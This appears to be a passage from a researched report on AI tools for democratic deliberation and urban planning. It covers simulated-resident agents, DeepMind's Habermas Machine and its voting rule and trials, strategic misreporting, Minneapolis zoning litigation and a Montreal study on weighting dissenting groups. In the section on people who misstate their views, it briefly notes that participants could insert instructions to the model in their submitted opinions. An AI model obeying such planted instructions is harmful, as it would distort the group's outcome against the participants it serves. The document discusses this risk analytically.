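| Procedure | What the person did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
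|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | argued with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | gave an interview, then an agent argued for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | gave an interview, then one AI system wrote the policy | 6.1 |

Participants rated agents and direct discussion about equally fair. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, the agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI system and direct discussion, but only a little over half on the ratings in the table. Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one complained that theirs had been "steamrolled". Participants changed their own budgets slightly more when they argued for themselves (15.4 percentage points) than when agents argued for them (13.9), so someone who sends an agent may learn a little less from the other side.

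The study did not include a discussion among people, and nobody's home depended on the result. When asked to compare the agents with such a discussion, participants were evenly split.

In a separate experiment, researchers randomly varied the instructions given to agents representing simulated people in 5,947 discussions. Agents told to write longer messages or to cooperate less moved the final budget closer to what their person wanted. Speaking later also helped, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models. As in the tenants' dispute, the richer side could pay for a better agent. A town could limit these advantages by giving everyone the same model, a word limit and a random place in the speaking order.

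The same team first let agents write policies freely on behalf of simulated people. In all 1,000 trials, the agents agreed and ended the discussion at the first opportunity. They disagreed only when the researchers gave them a fixed budget to divide. A housing simulation would need similar limits, such as a fixed site and budget, or the agents might simply agree that homes should be plentiful, cheap and low-rise.

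### A rough voice or none

The main argument for simulating future residents is that the board will make its decision even if nobody speaks for them. Often only the developer does, and the developer stands to profit. *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (2024), which describes the same approach as the Beijing system, presents LLM agents as an inexpensive way to generate possible opinions. A simulated resident need not be accurate to be useful in this way, because the board can judge each comment on its merits. One such comment might be that a family with a pram on the fifth floor will need a lift.

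This argument supports using simulations to find overlooked issues, but not counting simulated opinions. "Eight hundred of 1,000 future residents prefer balconies" sounds like a survey result, though the number may depend mainly on the model and on who wrote the profiles. A developer could fill a simulation with young couples who don't own cars, and opponents could fill theirs with families who own two. Unlike some faked comments, simulated opinions don't carry real people's names, but a busy board might still count them.

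The chief objection is that nobody authorised these agents to speak and nobody can withdraw them. Low and colleagues make a similar point about simulations in general, since the people in them cannot see, sanction or correct what the system does in their place. The lack of authorisation applies equally to a human advocate of the kind Susskind wanted, because future residents cannot appoint one either. A council could appoint an advocate for them, much as a court appoints a guardian for a child, and give that advocate an AI system to work with. The objection that nobody can withdraw the agents is harder to answer. Future residents cannot correct a human advocate, but the board can question her, check her claims and replace her, and she counts as one voice instead of a thousand.

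Even a simulated resident that argued well would change only what the board hears. Neighbours could still vote against local officials, delay the project or sue, and a simulated resident can't. The state law that voters kept in 2010 does more to shift power, because it gives some developers a way around local zoning regardless of who attends the hearing.

AI could also help the real residents who do attend hearings. *CoDesignAI* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Beijing design by having residents take part themselves while AI agents play the planners and designers who answer their questions. It is only a prototype, but it addresses an imbalance in the Massachusetts hearings, where many opponents were lawyers, engineers or architects who could quote the zoning rules. A renter with a reliable AI adviser could check their claims.

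A town could ask people in a similar position to the future residents, such as households on a housing waiting list, commuters from elsewhere, or tenants who recently moved into a similar block. Some of them will never get a flat in the new building, but they can say whether they would give up a lift for a lower rent, which neither Susskind's mediator nor an LLM could know on their behalf. Those who lack time for hearings could each have a personal agent, provided it first asks them about the scheme and shows them what it plans to say.

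## The Habermas Machine: an AI that drafts a group's common statement

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and tested in 2023, takes the opinions that members of a small group have written on a question and drafts a statement for all of them to endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the system and its trials with 5,734 people in Britain. They named it after Habermas because, as they read him, he proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

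### From five opinions to one statement

The system consists of two LLMs, both based on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. The larger, generative model writes draft statements. The smaller, a reward model, predicts how much a given person will agree with a given text. DeepMind trained both on sessions in which nearly 2,500 people discussed 1,630 questions in small groups. The generative model learned from statements that participants had rated highly, and the reward model learned from each person's ranking of the statements.

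Suppose five residents discuss whether the council should remove parking from a shopping street. One round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each resident has five minutes to write an opinion in private. In the trials, these averaged 65 words.
2. The generative model writes 16 draft statements based on the five opinions.
3. The reward model predicts, from each resident's opinion, how that resident would rank the 16 drafts.
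4. The Schulze method, the aggregation rule that Habermolt also uses, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
5. The residents rank these winners themselves, and the same rule picks the group's first statement.
6. Each resident writes a private critique of it.
7. The system drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, and the residents rank those too.
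8. The residents choose between the first statement and the revised one.

Under the Schulze method, a statement that beats every other statement in pairwise contests wins. Sometimes no statement does. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 6–3, B to C by 7–2, and C to A by 5–4. The method then compares chains of wins, where a chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest win. A's chain to C, through B, has a strength of six, while C's direct win over A has a strength of five. A's direct win over B has a strength of six, while B's chain to A, through C, has a strength of five. A therefore wins. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written all 16.

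The machine thus holds an election among simulated voters before the real ones see anything. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, January 2026), an assessment by several of the machine's developers, attributes most of the system's success in winning endorsement to this simulated election.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, DeepMind formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, which helped them, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their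 ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The Habermas Machine's lead over amateur mediators is modest. The human mediators had no critique round, so the comparison covers only first drafts. A professional such as Susan Sherry in Sacramento would also have asked people why they held their opinions before writing anything.

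Critiques improved the statements. In the three main trials, with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. To check whether they did so simply because they had put more effort in by then, the researchers gave 50 other groups revised statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher.

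The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. They subtracted the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five usually moves the score by 40, so the rise equals roughly one net change of side in every five discussions. In the first main trial, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

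Another 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation had an effect that exposure to other views alone did not. But these participants could not reply to one another, so the experiment does not compare the machine with a conversation. Groups converged similarly when human mediators wrote the preferred statement, which suggests that having a good common statement matters more than who writes it.

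To see how the machine treated minorities, the researchers used software that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then estimated how far the minority's opinions pulled the group statement towards their side. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, probably because most complaints about a first draft that suits the majority come from the minority.

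People's own views, however, shifted towards the majority more often than the minority. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. The measure is also limited for planning because it places a statement on a single scale from yes to no. A statement could strongly favour keeping parking and still omit one resident's need for a bay at the pharmacy door.

The last trial was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to match the British population. They discussed nine questions in small groups over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no statistical link between slanted statements and these shifts. The assembly heard no experts. It also had no comparison group, so the trial cannot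 show what the same people would have concluded after an ordinary discussion.

### The aggregation rule decides how much a minority gets

Suppose the five residents rate three statements from 1 to 7. Statement A would remove both rows of parking, B would remove one, and C would keep both.

| Statement | Rating from each of three members | Rating from each of two members | Sum of ratings | Lowest rating |
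|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: remove both rows | 7 | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| B: remove one row | 6 | 5 | 28 | 5 |
| C: keep all parking | 1 | 7 | 17 | 1 |

If only rankings count, A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so the Schulze method picks A. B wins if the group adds up the ratings or picks the statement that its least satisfied member likes best. Moving from A to B would lower three members' ratings by one point each and raise the other two members' ratings by four points each, but rankings don't record the size of these changes. A group that chooses a rule is therefore also deciding how much a majority should give up for a minority.

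There is still a good argument for rankings, because one person may mean no more by a 7 than another means by a 5, and people can exaggerate their ratings. If the three members know that the group will add up the ratings, they can rate B at 1 instead of 6, which lowers B's total to 13 and lets A win with 23. Under the lowest-rating rule, doing the same produces a three-way tie. Tessler and colleagues give both reasons for preferring rankings, and add that a designer could still adjust the rule to give minorities more weight.

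In 2022, DeepMind tried other rules in an earlier version of the system, ranging from a utilitarian one, which weighs everyone's predicted agreement equally, to one inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which considers only the most dissatisfied member. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) criticises the machine for a utilitarian idea of fairness, which judges an outcome by how much it satisfies people's preferences in total. That criticism fits the earlier version better than the 2024 one, which can pass over the statement with the highest total, as it would here. But his broader complaint applies to both versions, since the designers chose the rule and the participants had no say in it.

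The generative model matters as much as the voting rule. If none of its drafts had resembled A, B would have beaten C by three votes to two and won under the Schulze method as well. In the trials, 96% of group statements fell between the most opposed opinions in the group, which helps explain why minorities did better than the example suggests. But Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system did nothing to make the drafts diverse beyond preventing exact duplicates. The generative model therefore has some of the power Aalborg's Technical Department had when it decided which options reached the council. A council could check this power by publishing all 16 drafts or letting residents add their own.

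### From five people to a thousand

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic reforms face a trilemma: they can usually achieve only two of political equality, mass participation and thoughtful deliberation. A referendum treats votes equally and lets everyone take part, but many people vote without much thought. Online forums allow many people to argue, but the best organised can dominate. A citizens' assembly gives the members of a representative group equal time to think, but leaves out nearly everyone else.

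An AI mediator might ease the trilemma because a thousand people can write at once, whereas only one can usefully speak at a time in a meeting. However, the evidence covers only groups of about five, a size at which human mediators can still compete.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that the machine cannot scale to larger groups because it needs a separate reward model for every participant. That seems to be a misreading, since DeepMind's single reward model takes each person's opinion as input. A larger group would need more predictions but no new training for each member. The paper's other doubt, about how the quality of a statement changes as the number of opinions grows, is sounder. Nobody knew the answer, and a related system for 100 people had to process their opinions in batches of 20 or fewer.

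Current LLMs can read far more text at once, but a statement based on 1,000 opinions is still hard to check. Tessler and colleagues therefore propose working in layers, with 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, for example. The machine would find a common statement at each table, combine the statements of ten tables at a time, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at each layer and see where their point had disappeared.

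Layers can also distort the result. If each layer followed its majority, a view would need only six people at a table, six tables in a cluster and six clusters overall, so 216 well-placed residents out of 1,000 could decide the outcome. Random seating makes this extreme case very unlikely, but an organiser who chose the seating could bring the result closer to it.

Even with random seating, a minority's objection could disappear between layers. If 300 residents oppose a scheme, about three of them will sit at each of the 100 tables. If every table's statement leaves out their objection, the next layer receives 100 favourable statements and no sign of dissent. In the trials, the machine kept minority views in proportion, but nobody has shown that it would do so three times in a row. Each table could guard against losing the objection by sending up its strongest one along with its statement.

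A larger capacity also doesn't bring in absent people. At the Massachusetts housing hearings, neighbours had more reason to attend than future residents did, and moving the meetings online barely changed the mix of speakers. A machine that gives every participant equal weight would reproduce that imbalance unless the organisers recruited a balanced group first.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

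Several philosophers and political theorists object to the goal of agreement itself. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive it is. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, argue that the machine's designers misread Habermas. They say Habermas thinks people who argue seriously must be open to agreement, but does not consider agreement the purpose of argument or the test of its success. The Noema essay *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* adds that the designers built a system to move people towards agreement and then counted agreement as evidence that it worked.

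The developers answer one part of the objection better than the other. They reply that a common statement need not hide disagreement. It can record that a group agrees on loading bays and disagrees about the cycle track, and people may endorse it as a fair account even if they dislike where the group stands. The machine would then help the parties see what they still have to negotiate or vote on, which is compatible with agonism.

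However, DeepMind trained the system to win endorsement, so it will describe a disagreement only if members like statements that do so. A high endorsement score also cannot show whether people understood the other side's reasons or merely found the wording harmless. Palomo Hernández points out that the procedure cannot end in a finding that the parties' positions are irreconcilable. This is a serious gap for a planning mediator, but it looks easy to fill by adding "we do not agree" to the statements that members rank.

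The critics also object that participants never meet. Oleart and Palomo Hernández call the result "deliberation without citizens", because people write and rank alone while an algorithm fits their views together. A resident can challenge the draft but cannot ask the shopkeeper how he knows that his customers drive. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

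Privacy also has advantages, because nobody can interrupt and a tenant can disagree with her neighbours without their knowing. In surveys after the trials, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. Tessler and colleagues accept that the method gives people little chance to build trust or empathy, and say it is unclear whether a proposal needs these to last. Trust may matter less for a paragraph on the voting age than it did in Sacramento, where the members had to keep working together for decades after they signed.

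Palomo Hernández also objects that seemingly technical choices are political. DeepMind wrote 175 sample questions, had an LLM generate thousands more, and removed those that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, so the company decided what people could discuss. He concedes that a group could use the machine on its own questions, so this is a fault of the experiment more than of the system. But a council that used the machine would also have to choose its questions. "How should we redesign the street?" and "Which row of parking should we remove?" would lead to different statements from the same residents.

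His concern about organised groups is harder to answer. The machine treats everyone as an individual, while he and Oleart argue that democracy depends on bodies such as parties, unions and social movements. They would rather strengthen groups that lack a public voice than improve how small discussions are run. In Aalborg, better drafting would have done little for the cyclists, who were less organised than the shop owners. But an AI mediator need not weaken organised groups. A tenants' association could discuss the developer's plans among its members, use the machine to draft its negotiating position, and then send a representative to the talks.

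Some critics' concerns suggest improvements that a designer could test. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes linking each clause of a statement to the contributions that influenced it. To test a link, the system would rewrite the clause without that contribution and check whether the clause changed. Participants could challenge a clause, each statement would have to name at least one unresolved conflict of values, and people would have the right to reject the result. The design has no trial results, but it would let the resident who asked for a pharmacy bay find out what happened to her request.

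### People who misstate their views

The machine relies on people writing what they think, but in negotiations they often have a reason not to. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a group averages its members' estimates and a member who thinks the others' are too low can raise the average by reporting a figure higher than his real estimate.

Suppose five residents say how many of 40 parking spaces the street should keep, and their honest answers are 0, 10, 10, 20 and 40. The average is 16. If the person who wants 20 says 40 instead, the average becomes 20, exactly what he wanted. The council could use the middle answer, which is 10 whether or not he exaggerates. This works because the answers are numbers on a single line, but paragraphs about parking, safety and deliveries have no middle one. Researchers have proved that for such choices,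 every reasonable rule sometimes lets people gain by lying.

Participants in the Habermas Machine can misstate their views in their opinions, rankings or critiques. The critique may be the most tempting place to do so, because the trials suggest that complaints from a minority pull the revised statement towards the minority's view. A resident who could live with the first draft might therefore still attack it. Exaggerating an opinion is riskier for the participant, because the reward model may predict that he would reject every compromise, and the system may then choose a statement that satisfies the other four participants.

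Tessler and colleagues think the effects of such behaviour are hard to predict because the system is complex, but that people may learn to manipulate it with repeated use. In planning, this would favour a developer's consultants, who might take part in twenty such exercises, over a tenants' group, which would probably take part in one. The consultants could also practise on their own copy, since DeepMind has published code for the system. Participants may even try to insert instructions to the model in their opinions, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns that operators cannot prevent this by restricting access, because citizens have to submit text.

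Human mediators face bluffing too, but they can test a demand in a private caucus, as Stulberg wanted them to. DeepMind's researchers call their system a "caucus mediator" because it deals with each person privately. But it doesn't ask questions about the paragraph each person submits, so it offers the privacy of a caucus without testing demands. A current LLM could ask follow-up questions, though participants would then have to decide how much to tell it.

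### People whom the machine misreads

Honest people can also lose influence if the reward model predicts their preferences poorly. Tessler and colleagues cite research that found LLMs handled non-standard English less well, and warn that the model may be less accurate for people who write that way. People who struggle to put their views in writing face the same risk. People over 65 were under-represented among the trial participants who supplied the training data, and older people are among those most likely to need parking close to a shop.

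A single wrong prediction can change the result. In the three-statement example, suppose the reward model reverses the ranking of one of A's three supporters and predicts that she prefers C, then B, then A. C now beats each of the other statements by three votes to two. The real members still rank the statements they receive, but they can correct the mistake only if those statements include a better one.

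A high average accuracy would not settle this, because most of the errors may affect one group. Before using such a system, a council could ask people from each part of the town to rank some drafts, then compare their rankings with the system's predictions. Tessler and colleagues suggest two safeguards during the discussion: showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and asking a participant for more detail when the prediction is uncertain.

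Newer models alone may not solve the problem. In DeepMind's tests, the small reward model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model from 2024, because it had learned from people's actual rankings. Today's LLMs are far more capable than either, so a builder would have to repeat the comparison. The training data would still matter, since a model can learn only the preferences of people who contributed data.

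### Statements that nobody minds

The easiest way to get everyone to endorse a text is to leave out whatever someone might oppose. "Our street should be safe, lively and open to all" would please both cyclists and shopkeepers, but the engineer would learn nothing from it. DeepMind's statements were informative in small groups, but Tessler and colleagues expect that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could produce short, bland ones.

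The public website Habermolt, where personal AI agents write and rank statements for their users, offers some evidence. Low and colleagues took the opinions from ten of its discussions and compared ten ways of producing a common statement. Two LLMs acted as judges. They scored how specific each statement was from 1 to 5, and also judged whether it represented each participant better than a plain summary did. Three of the methods compare as follows, with the first judge's score before the second's:

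| Method | Represents the participant better than the plain summary | Specific enough to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements, Schulze method picks one | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One LLM writes a statement and has instructions to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One LLM writes a plain summary | 50% by definition | 1.8 / 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be both as representative and as practical as possible, because naming an actor or a deadline loses some supporters. The scores support this only in part. Both LLM judges, working from users' profiles, found the specific statements more practical than the plain summaries, but the first found them less representative and the second found them more so. No user rated the statements. The result suggests that how bland a statement is depends partly on the instructions, which an operator can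 change. A mediator could first find a statement that the group accepts, then ask for a version with dates and costs and see who withdraws support.

Endorsement also seems to be a poor guide to quality. *Agora* (2026) tested a tool that teaches people to find consensus by practising with AI characters. Its users wrote better consensus statements than a comparison group, but the two groups' statements had similar predicted support. A council that judged an AI mediator only by approval ratings might therefore not notice if its statements got worse.

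### What is missing compared with a planning negotiation

Participants in the DeepMind trials faced no consequences for failing to agree, such as losing a home or parking space, and nobody had to carry out the statement they endorsed. Tessler and colleagues themselves ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

A group's vote can pick a statement that some members like less than their fallback, which is what they would get without an agreement. If each of the five residents in the earlier example rated having no agreement at 4, the two who rate A at 1 would do better by walking out than by accepting A, and the three who rate C at 1 would do better by walking out than by accepting C. Everyone prefers B to no agreement, but B loses to A under the Schulze method. If the two who dislike A could count on keeping all their parking without a deal, and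 so rated no agreement at 7, they would reject B as well. No voting rule could then produce a lasting agreement unless something made their fallback worse or someone added a benefit for them to the deal.

Equal votes also work poorly when parties have unequal power. If 80 tenant households and a developer ranked statements about a new block, the tenants would outvote the developer 80 to 1, but the developer could ignore the result because it owns the site. The Sacramento Water Forum dealt with this by requiring three-quarters of each bloc to support a proposal. A planning version of the machine could do something similar by asking each party to rank "no agreement" along with the drafts, then discarding any draft that ranks below "no agreement" for a party the deal needs. That would make deals more likely to hold but also build the developer's advantage into the procedure. Susskind would object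 to this, though Sherry probably would not.

The machine would probably have done little to resolve the dispute over Sacramento's river. A statement that everyone valued both fish and a reliable supply might have won wide support, but it would not have settled who takes less water in a dry year. The parties also had to renegotiate when they found an error in the river model. The machine does not check facts, so it cannot look for such errors. As Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. If all five residents had read in Aalborg's newspaper that the town's trade depended on motorists, the machine could have presented this as common ground.

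A current system could search the evidence and give all parties the same briefing. Tessler and colleagues suggest this, but warn that the system may steer the discussion through its choice of facts. As with Sacramento's joint fact-finding, the parties would have to agree on the questions and sources and would need a way to challenge the briefing.

Field use has not yet tested these points. Oleart and Palomo Hernández reported in 2025 that the machine had been used only in experiments and that its designers did not plan to offer it to the public. In July 2025, the D.C. Office of the Chief Technology Officer began a pilot of a related tool, Deliberation.io, to gather residents' views before a public meeting on the city's use of AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, one of its makers, the platform can question people about their opinions, display preferences and draft policy text,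 and partners in Ghana have also used it. StateScoop reported four months later that the D.C. office credited the platform with helping officials understand how residents felt about AI. However, the office had helped to build the platform, and the residents were only being consulted and did not have to reach agreement with one another.

A more realistic use in planning would be to draft a text for people to negotiate over. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could handle a first phase of a multi-party negotiation and leave the details of high-stakes agreements to existing methods. In the dispute over the street, the machine could produce three drafts overnight from the residents' comments and list the main objections to each. The shopkeepers' association, the disabled residents' group and the council would still have to decide which draft they could accept, and the council would have to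 budget for the loading bay.

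## Minneapolis and Montreal: disagreement that discussion does not remove

In December 2018, Minneapolis became the first major US city to vote to end zoning that allowed only single-family houses. The vote came after two years of public discussion, and lawsuits over the plan went on for six years afterward. A mediator looking for a statement that everyone could endorse would probably have failed, because some residents opposed the plan's basic aim.

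### The plan and its opponents

*Communicative and Agonistic Planning Theories in the Face of Populist Rhetoric* (Mattila, Hirvola and Borrup, 2025) uses the Minneapolis dispute to examine how planners should respond to angry opposition. Minneapolis has about 430,000 people and had set aside 70% of its residential land for single-family houses. Racial covenants (clauses that barred non-white buyers) and restrictive zoning had helped segregate the city, and the planners wanted to undo some of the damage. Their first draft allowed four homes on any plot, and the final plan allowed three. The plan also allowed larger buildings along public transport routes and dropped the rule that new buildings must have off-street parking.

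The public sent in more than 10,000 comments, most of them supportive or neutral. A group called Minneapolis for Everyone led the opposition and handed out lawn signs. A blog that favoured the plan mapped the signs and found them mainly in the wealthiest areas.

Mattila and colleagues picked out comments they consider populist, meaning that the writers set "the people" against an arrogant or corrupt elite and appealed to anger. One resident wrote that "A minority is trying to shove a plan down our throats". Another thought renters never share homeowners' interests. An older resident called it ageist to tell elderly people to cycle or take the bus. Others called the plan a gift to developers, or said that the greenest building is one that nobody tears down.

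Mattila and colleagues use the work of the Argentine political theorist Ernesto Laclau to explain how these people could form one movement even though they wanted different things. In his account, separate demands join into a "chain of equivalence" when the authorities reject all of them. The people making them need to share only an opponent and a word vague enough for each to read their own demand into it. In the French and Russian revolutions, "bread" came to stand for justice in general. In Minneapolis, "sustainability" helped unite residents who wanted to keep driving and conservationists who wanted to keep old buildings.

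### A separate answer to each complaint

The planners responded to the complaints one at a time. They ran architectural "fit tests" to show residents who feared ugly blocks that small, well-designed apartment buildings could stand beside houses. They asked older homeowners to imagine the home they might need later in life, which could be an apartment in the kind of building they opposed. They also kept stressing affordable housing, a goal that few people reject.

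Laclau thought officials could break a chain of equivalence by treating each demand as a separate administrative matter. Mattila and colleagues believe this happened in Minneapolis, but they infer it from the course of events. Other explanations also fit, since most commenters had never opposed the plan and the planners had already reduced the proposed maximum from four homes per plot to three.

The two schools of planning theory would have advised different responses. A communicative planner looks for the concern behind an angry comment, offers evidence and asks people to justify what they want. An agonistic planner accepts anger as a normal part of politics and asks whether a demand challenges an unequal order or defends it. Applied to three of the comments, this might mean:

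| Comment | Communicative planner | Agonistic planner |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is a gift to developers | publishes estimates of profits and affordable homes, and discusses them | keeps the question of who profits from growth open in public |
| Renters don't share homeowners' interests | asks what went wrong with past neighbours, and brings renters into the discussion | opposes the demand openly, as a defence of privilege |
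| Older people can't cycle or take the bus | finds out who needs parking, and where | asks whether older people lack power in the city |

The agonistic test is hard to apply to the last comment, because its writer may own an expensive house and also be unable to cycle. Mattila and colleagues acknowledge that many people see themselves as underdogs. They suggest that reasoned discussion can help planners distinguish a claim to equal rights from an attempt to regain a lost privilege, so an agonistic planner would need some communicative methods too. They also point out that the planners' approach may have quietened critics of developers, whose voices agonists would regret losing, as well as opponents of renters.

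An AI system that sorts comments by theme could unintentionally split up an opposition in the same way. It might file the complaint about developers under "affordability" and the one about old buildings under "heritage", then draft a polite reply to each. The council would learn what people disliked about the plan but might miss that many of them distrusted the council. A better tool would also report what commenters think of the process and who they believe gains from it.

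### What both theories leave out

Mäntysalo and colleagues argue that both schools neglect institutions, meaning the laws and settled norms that make democratic decisions binding and acceptable. Communicative planners concentrate on particular discussions and tend to see outside rules as constraints. John Forester, for example, observes that people who disagree about the Bible may still agree on where to put the stop signs. Even when they agree, somebody needs the authority to put up the signs, and rules made before the meeting determine who counts as a stakeholder. Small local groups may also agree too easily, since people hold back good arguments to protect their friendships.

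When agonists write about institutions, they mostly criticise them. Chantal Mouffe gives little guidance on what the shared rules of conflict should be or how a conflict ends in a decision.

Mäntysalo and colleagues want planners to judge the democratic system as a whole. A protest can improve the system by exposing a grievance that an orderly forum missed. A forum can be useful without reaching agreement if it clarifies the dispute and leaves the decision to a vote or bargaining. The losers then have a reason to comply even if they still disagree, because an established procedure gave the winners authority to decide.

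Institutions largely decided the Minneapolis dispute. In December 2018, Smart Growth Minneapolis and two bird conservation groups sued under a 1971 state environmental law that allowed citizen lawsuits, arguing that the plan would pollute lakes and reduce wildlife habitat. The state's Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2021. The city later had to return to its older zoning, which left it unclear whether building projects could proceed.

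In May 2024 an appeals court reinstated the plan. Axios' *New ruling revives Minneapolis' 2040 plan* (2024) reports that the court held that the lower-court judge should have required the opponents to prove the older plan was any better for the environment. The ruling also mattered for bargaining, because while the older zoning applied, the opponents had what they wanted and little reason to settle.

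State legislators then exempted city plans from this kind of environmental review. On 13 January 2025 a judge dismissed the case, writing that the new law "quite simply makes it impossible for Smart Growth to prevail" (Hughes, 2025, *Judge dismisses environmental lawsuit against the city of Minneapolis*).

### When to close a debate

*Temporalities of Closure in Urban Planning Conflicts* (Eranti and Zhelnina, 2025) defines closure as the moment when people stop actively contesting a planning decision. By that definition, the council's 2018 vote did not bring closure, which came in 2025 at the earliest.

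The main argument for closing a debate is that delay favours whoever likes the old rules, because those rules stay in force while people argue. In Minneapolis, the people harmed by delay included those who might have lived in the new homes. Planning also exists to give people some certainty about what they and their neighbours may build.

Those who want radical change also need closure. Hirvola (2025) argues in *Building illusory unity with Ernesto Laclau* that too much emphasis on disagreement can prevent the decisions that would change the system. People have to unite behind a new arrangement at some point, even though their unity is partly an illusion and will not last.

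Closure risks silencing people who are right. The Minneapolis case ended because legislators changed the law during the lawsuit, so its dismissal did not settle whether the plan would harm the lakes. A losing side may accept closure more easily if the decision records its objections and comes up for review. Minneapolis has to update its plan every ten years, which gives opponents another chance to object and allows time to collect evidence.

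Some of that evidence already exists. In *Unpacking supply and demand in rent trends since the Minneapolis 2040 Plan*, Hembre, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) counted 87 new buildings with two to four homes between 2020 and 2024. These added 225 homes, compared with 11,503 in larger apartment buildings. The most disputed part of the plan had therefore done little to change the city, although the figures leave out houses that owners converted into flats, and the lawsuit may have discouraged builders.

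Rents grew more slowly than in similar cities, but Hembre and colleagues suspect that weak demand explains this better than new supply. Gu and Munro estimate that rents were 17.5–34% lower than they would have been without the reform, and also point to weaker demand. These early figures give little support to either the opponents' fears for their neighbourhoods or the supporters' hopes that new supply would make housing cheaper.

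### What an average hides in Montreal

A city might try to avoid such fights by asking residents to rate its streets and acting on the average. Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025), in *Negotiative Alignment*, studied what the average would leave out. They recruited 35 Montreal residents through community organisations, focusing on marginalised groups such as wheelchair users, older people, LGBTQ people and recent immigrants. Some took part in more than one of the study's three parts:

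- 28 people gave interviews of 40 to 90 minutes about public spaces.
- 12 people looked at images of 20 streets and rated each street from 1 to 4 for inclusivity, accessibility, aesthetics and practicality. They did this alone first, then discussed their ratings in groups of three to five.
- 17 people ranked seven images from best to worst on each of 12 criteria, including comfort, beauty and security.

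On the accessibility scale, 1 meant "inaccessible" and 4 meant "fully accessible for all users". In these three cases, the average looked tolerable although disabled participants gave the lowest possible rating:

| Street and criterion | Disabled participants | Average of all groups | Score agreed in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rue de la Commune, accessibility | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Place d'Armes, accessibility | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
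| A third street, practicality | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Discussion brought the third street's score much closer to the disabled participants' rating. On Rue de la Commune, it moved the score away from their rating, to the maximum. With so few people, the difference may depend on who happened to be in the room. Still, an agreed score can hide an exclusion even better than an average does, and it looks more legitimate.

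Discussion settled some disagreements about facts, such as whether a street had a ramp, but not those that came from people's values or identities. LGBTQ participants often liked lively streets with flags and safe-space signs, while older participants tended to rate the same streets lower because of noise and crowding. Even when people agree that cobblestones look attractive and obstruct wheelchairs, they can still disagree about whether to keep them.

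*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis that draws on the same research, reports that discussion increased agreement on all four criteria but that inclusivity remained the most contested. People disagreed about inclusivity even when the images were clear, so poor images did not fully explain the disagreement.

Mushkani and colleagues call the disagreements systematic, but the sample is too small to establish that. Each identity group in the ratings had only two people, so a one-point change in one person's mark moved the group's score by half a point. The study also had no comparison group of other residents. It can show that an average may hide an exclusion, but not how Montreal's wheelchair users in general see these streets. The participants also had no budget to divide and nothing to lose if they disagreed.

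### Giving more weight to whoever disagrees

Mushkani and colleagues propose a method called negotiative alignment, in which an AI system keeps each group's ratings separate and changes the groups' weights as disagreements appear. Their prototype works as follows:

1. Every group starts with the same weight, and the system calculates the weighted average of their ratings.
2. It measures how far each group's rating is from that average.
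3. It divides each distance by the total of all the distances, which gives each group's share of the disagreement.
4. Each group's new weight is halfway between its old weight and its share of the disagreement.
5. The system repeats these steps until the weights almost stop changing, or for ten rounds.

They demonstrate it with the inclusivity ratings for Vivian Avenue:

| Group | Rating | Starting weight | Weight after one update |
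|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ participants | 3.0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Disabled participants | 2.0 | 0.167 | 0.101 |
| Older women | 1.7 | 0.167 | 0.182 |
| Older men | 2.0 | 0.167 | 0.101 |
| Young men | 2.0 | 0.167 | 0.101 |
| Young women | 1.7 | 0.167 | 0.182 |

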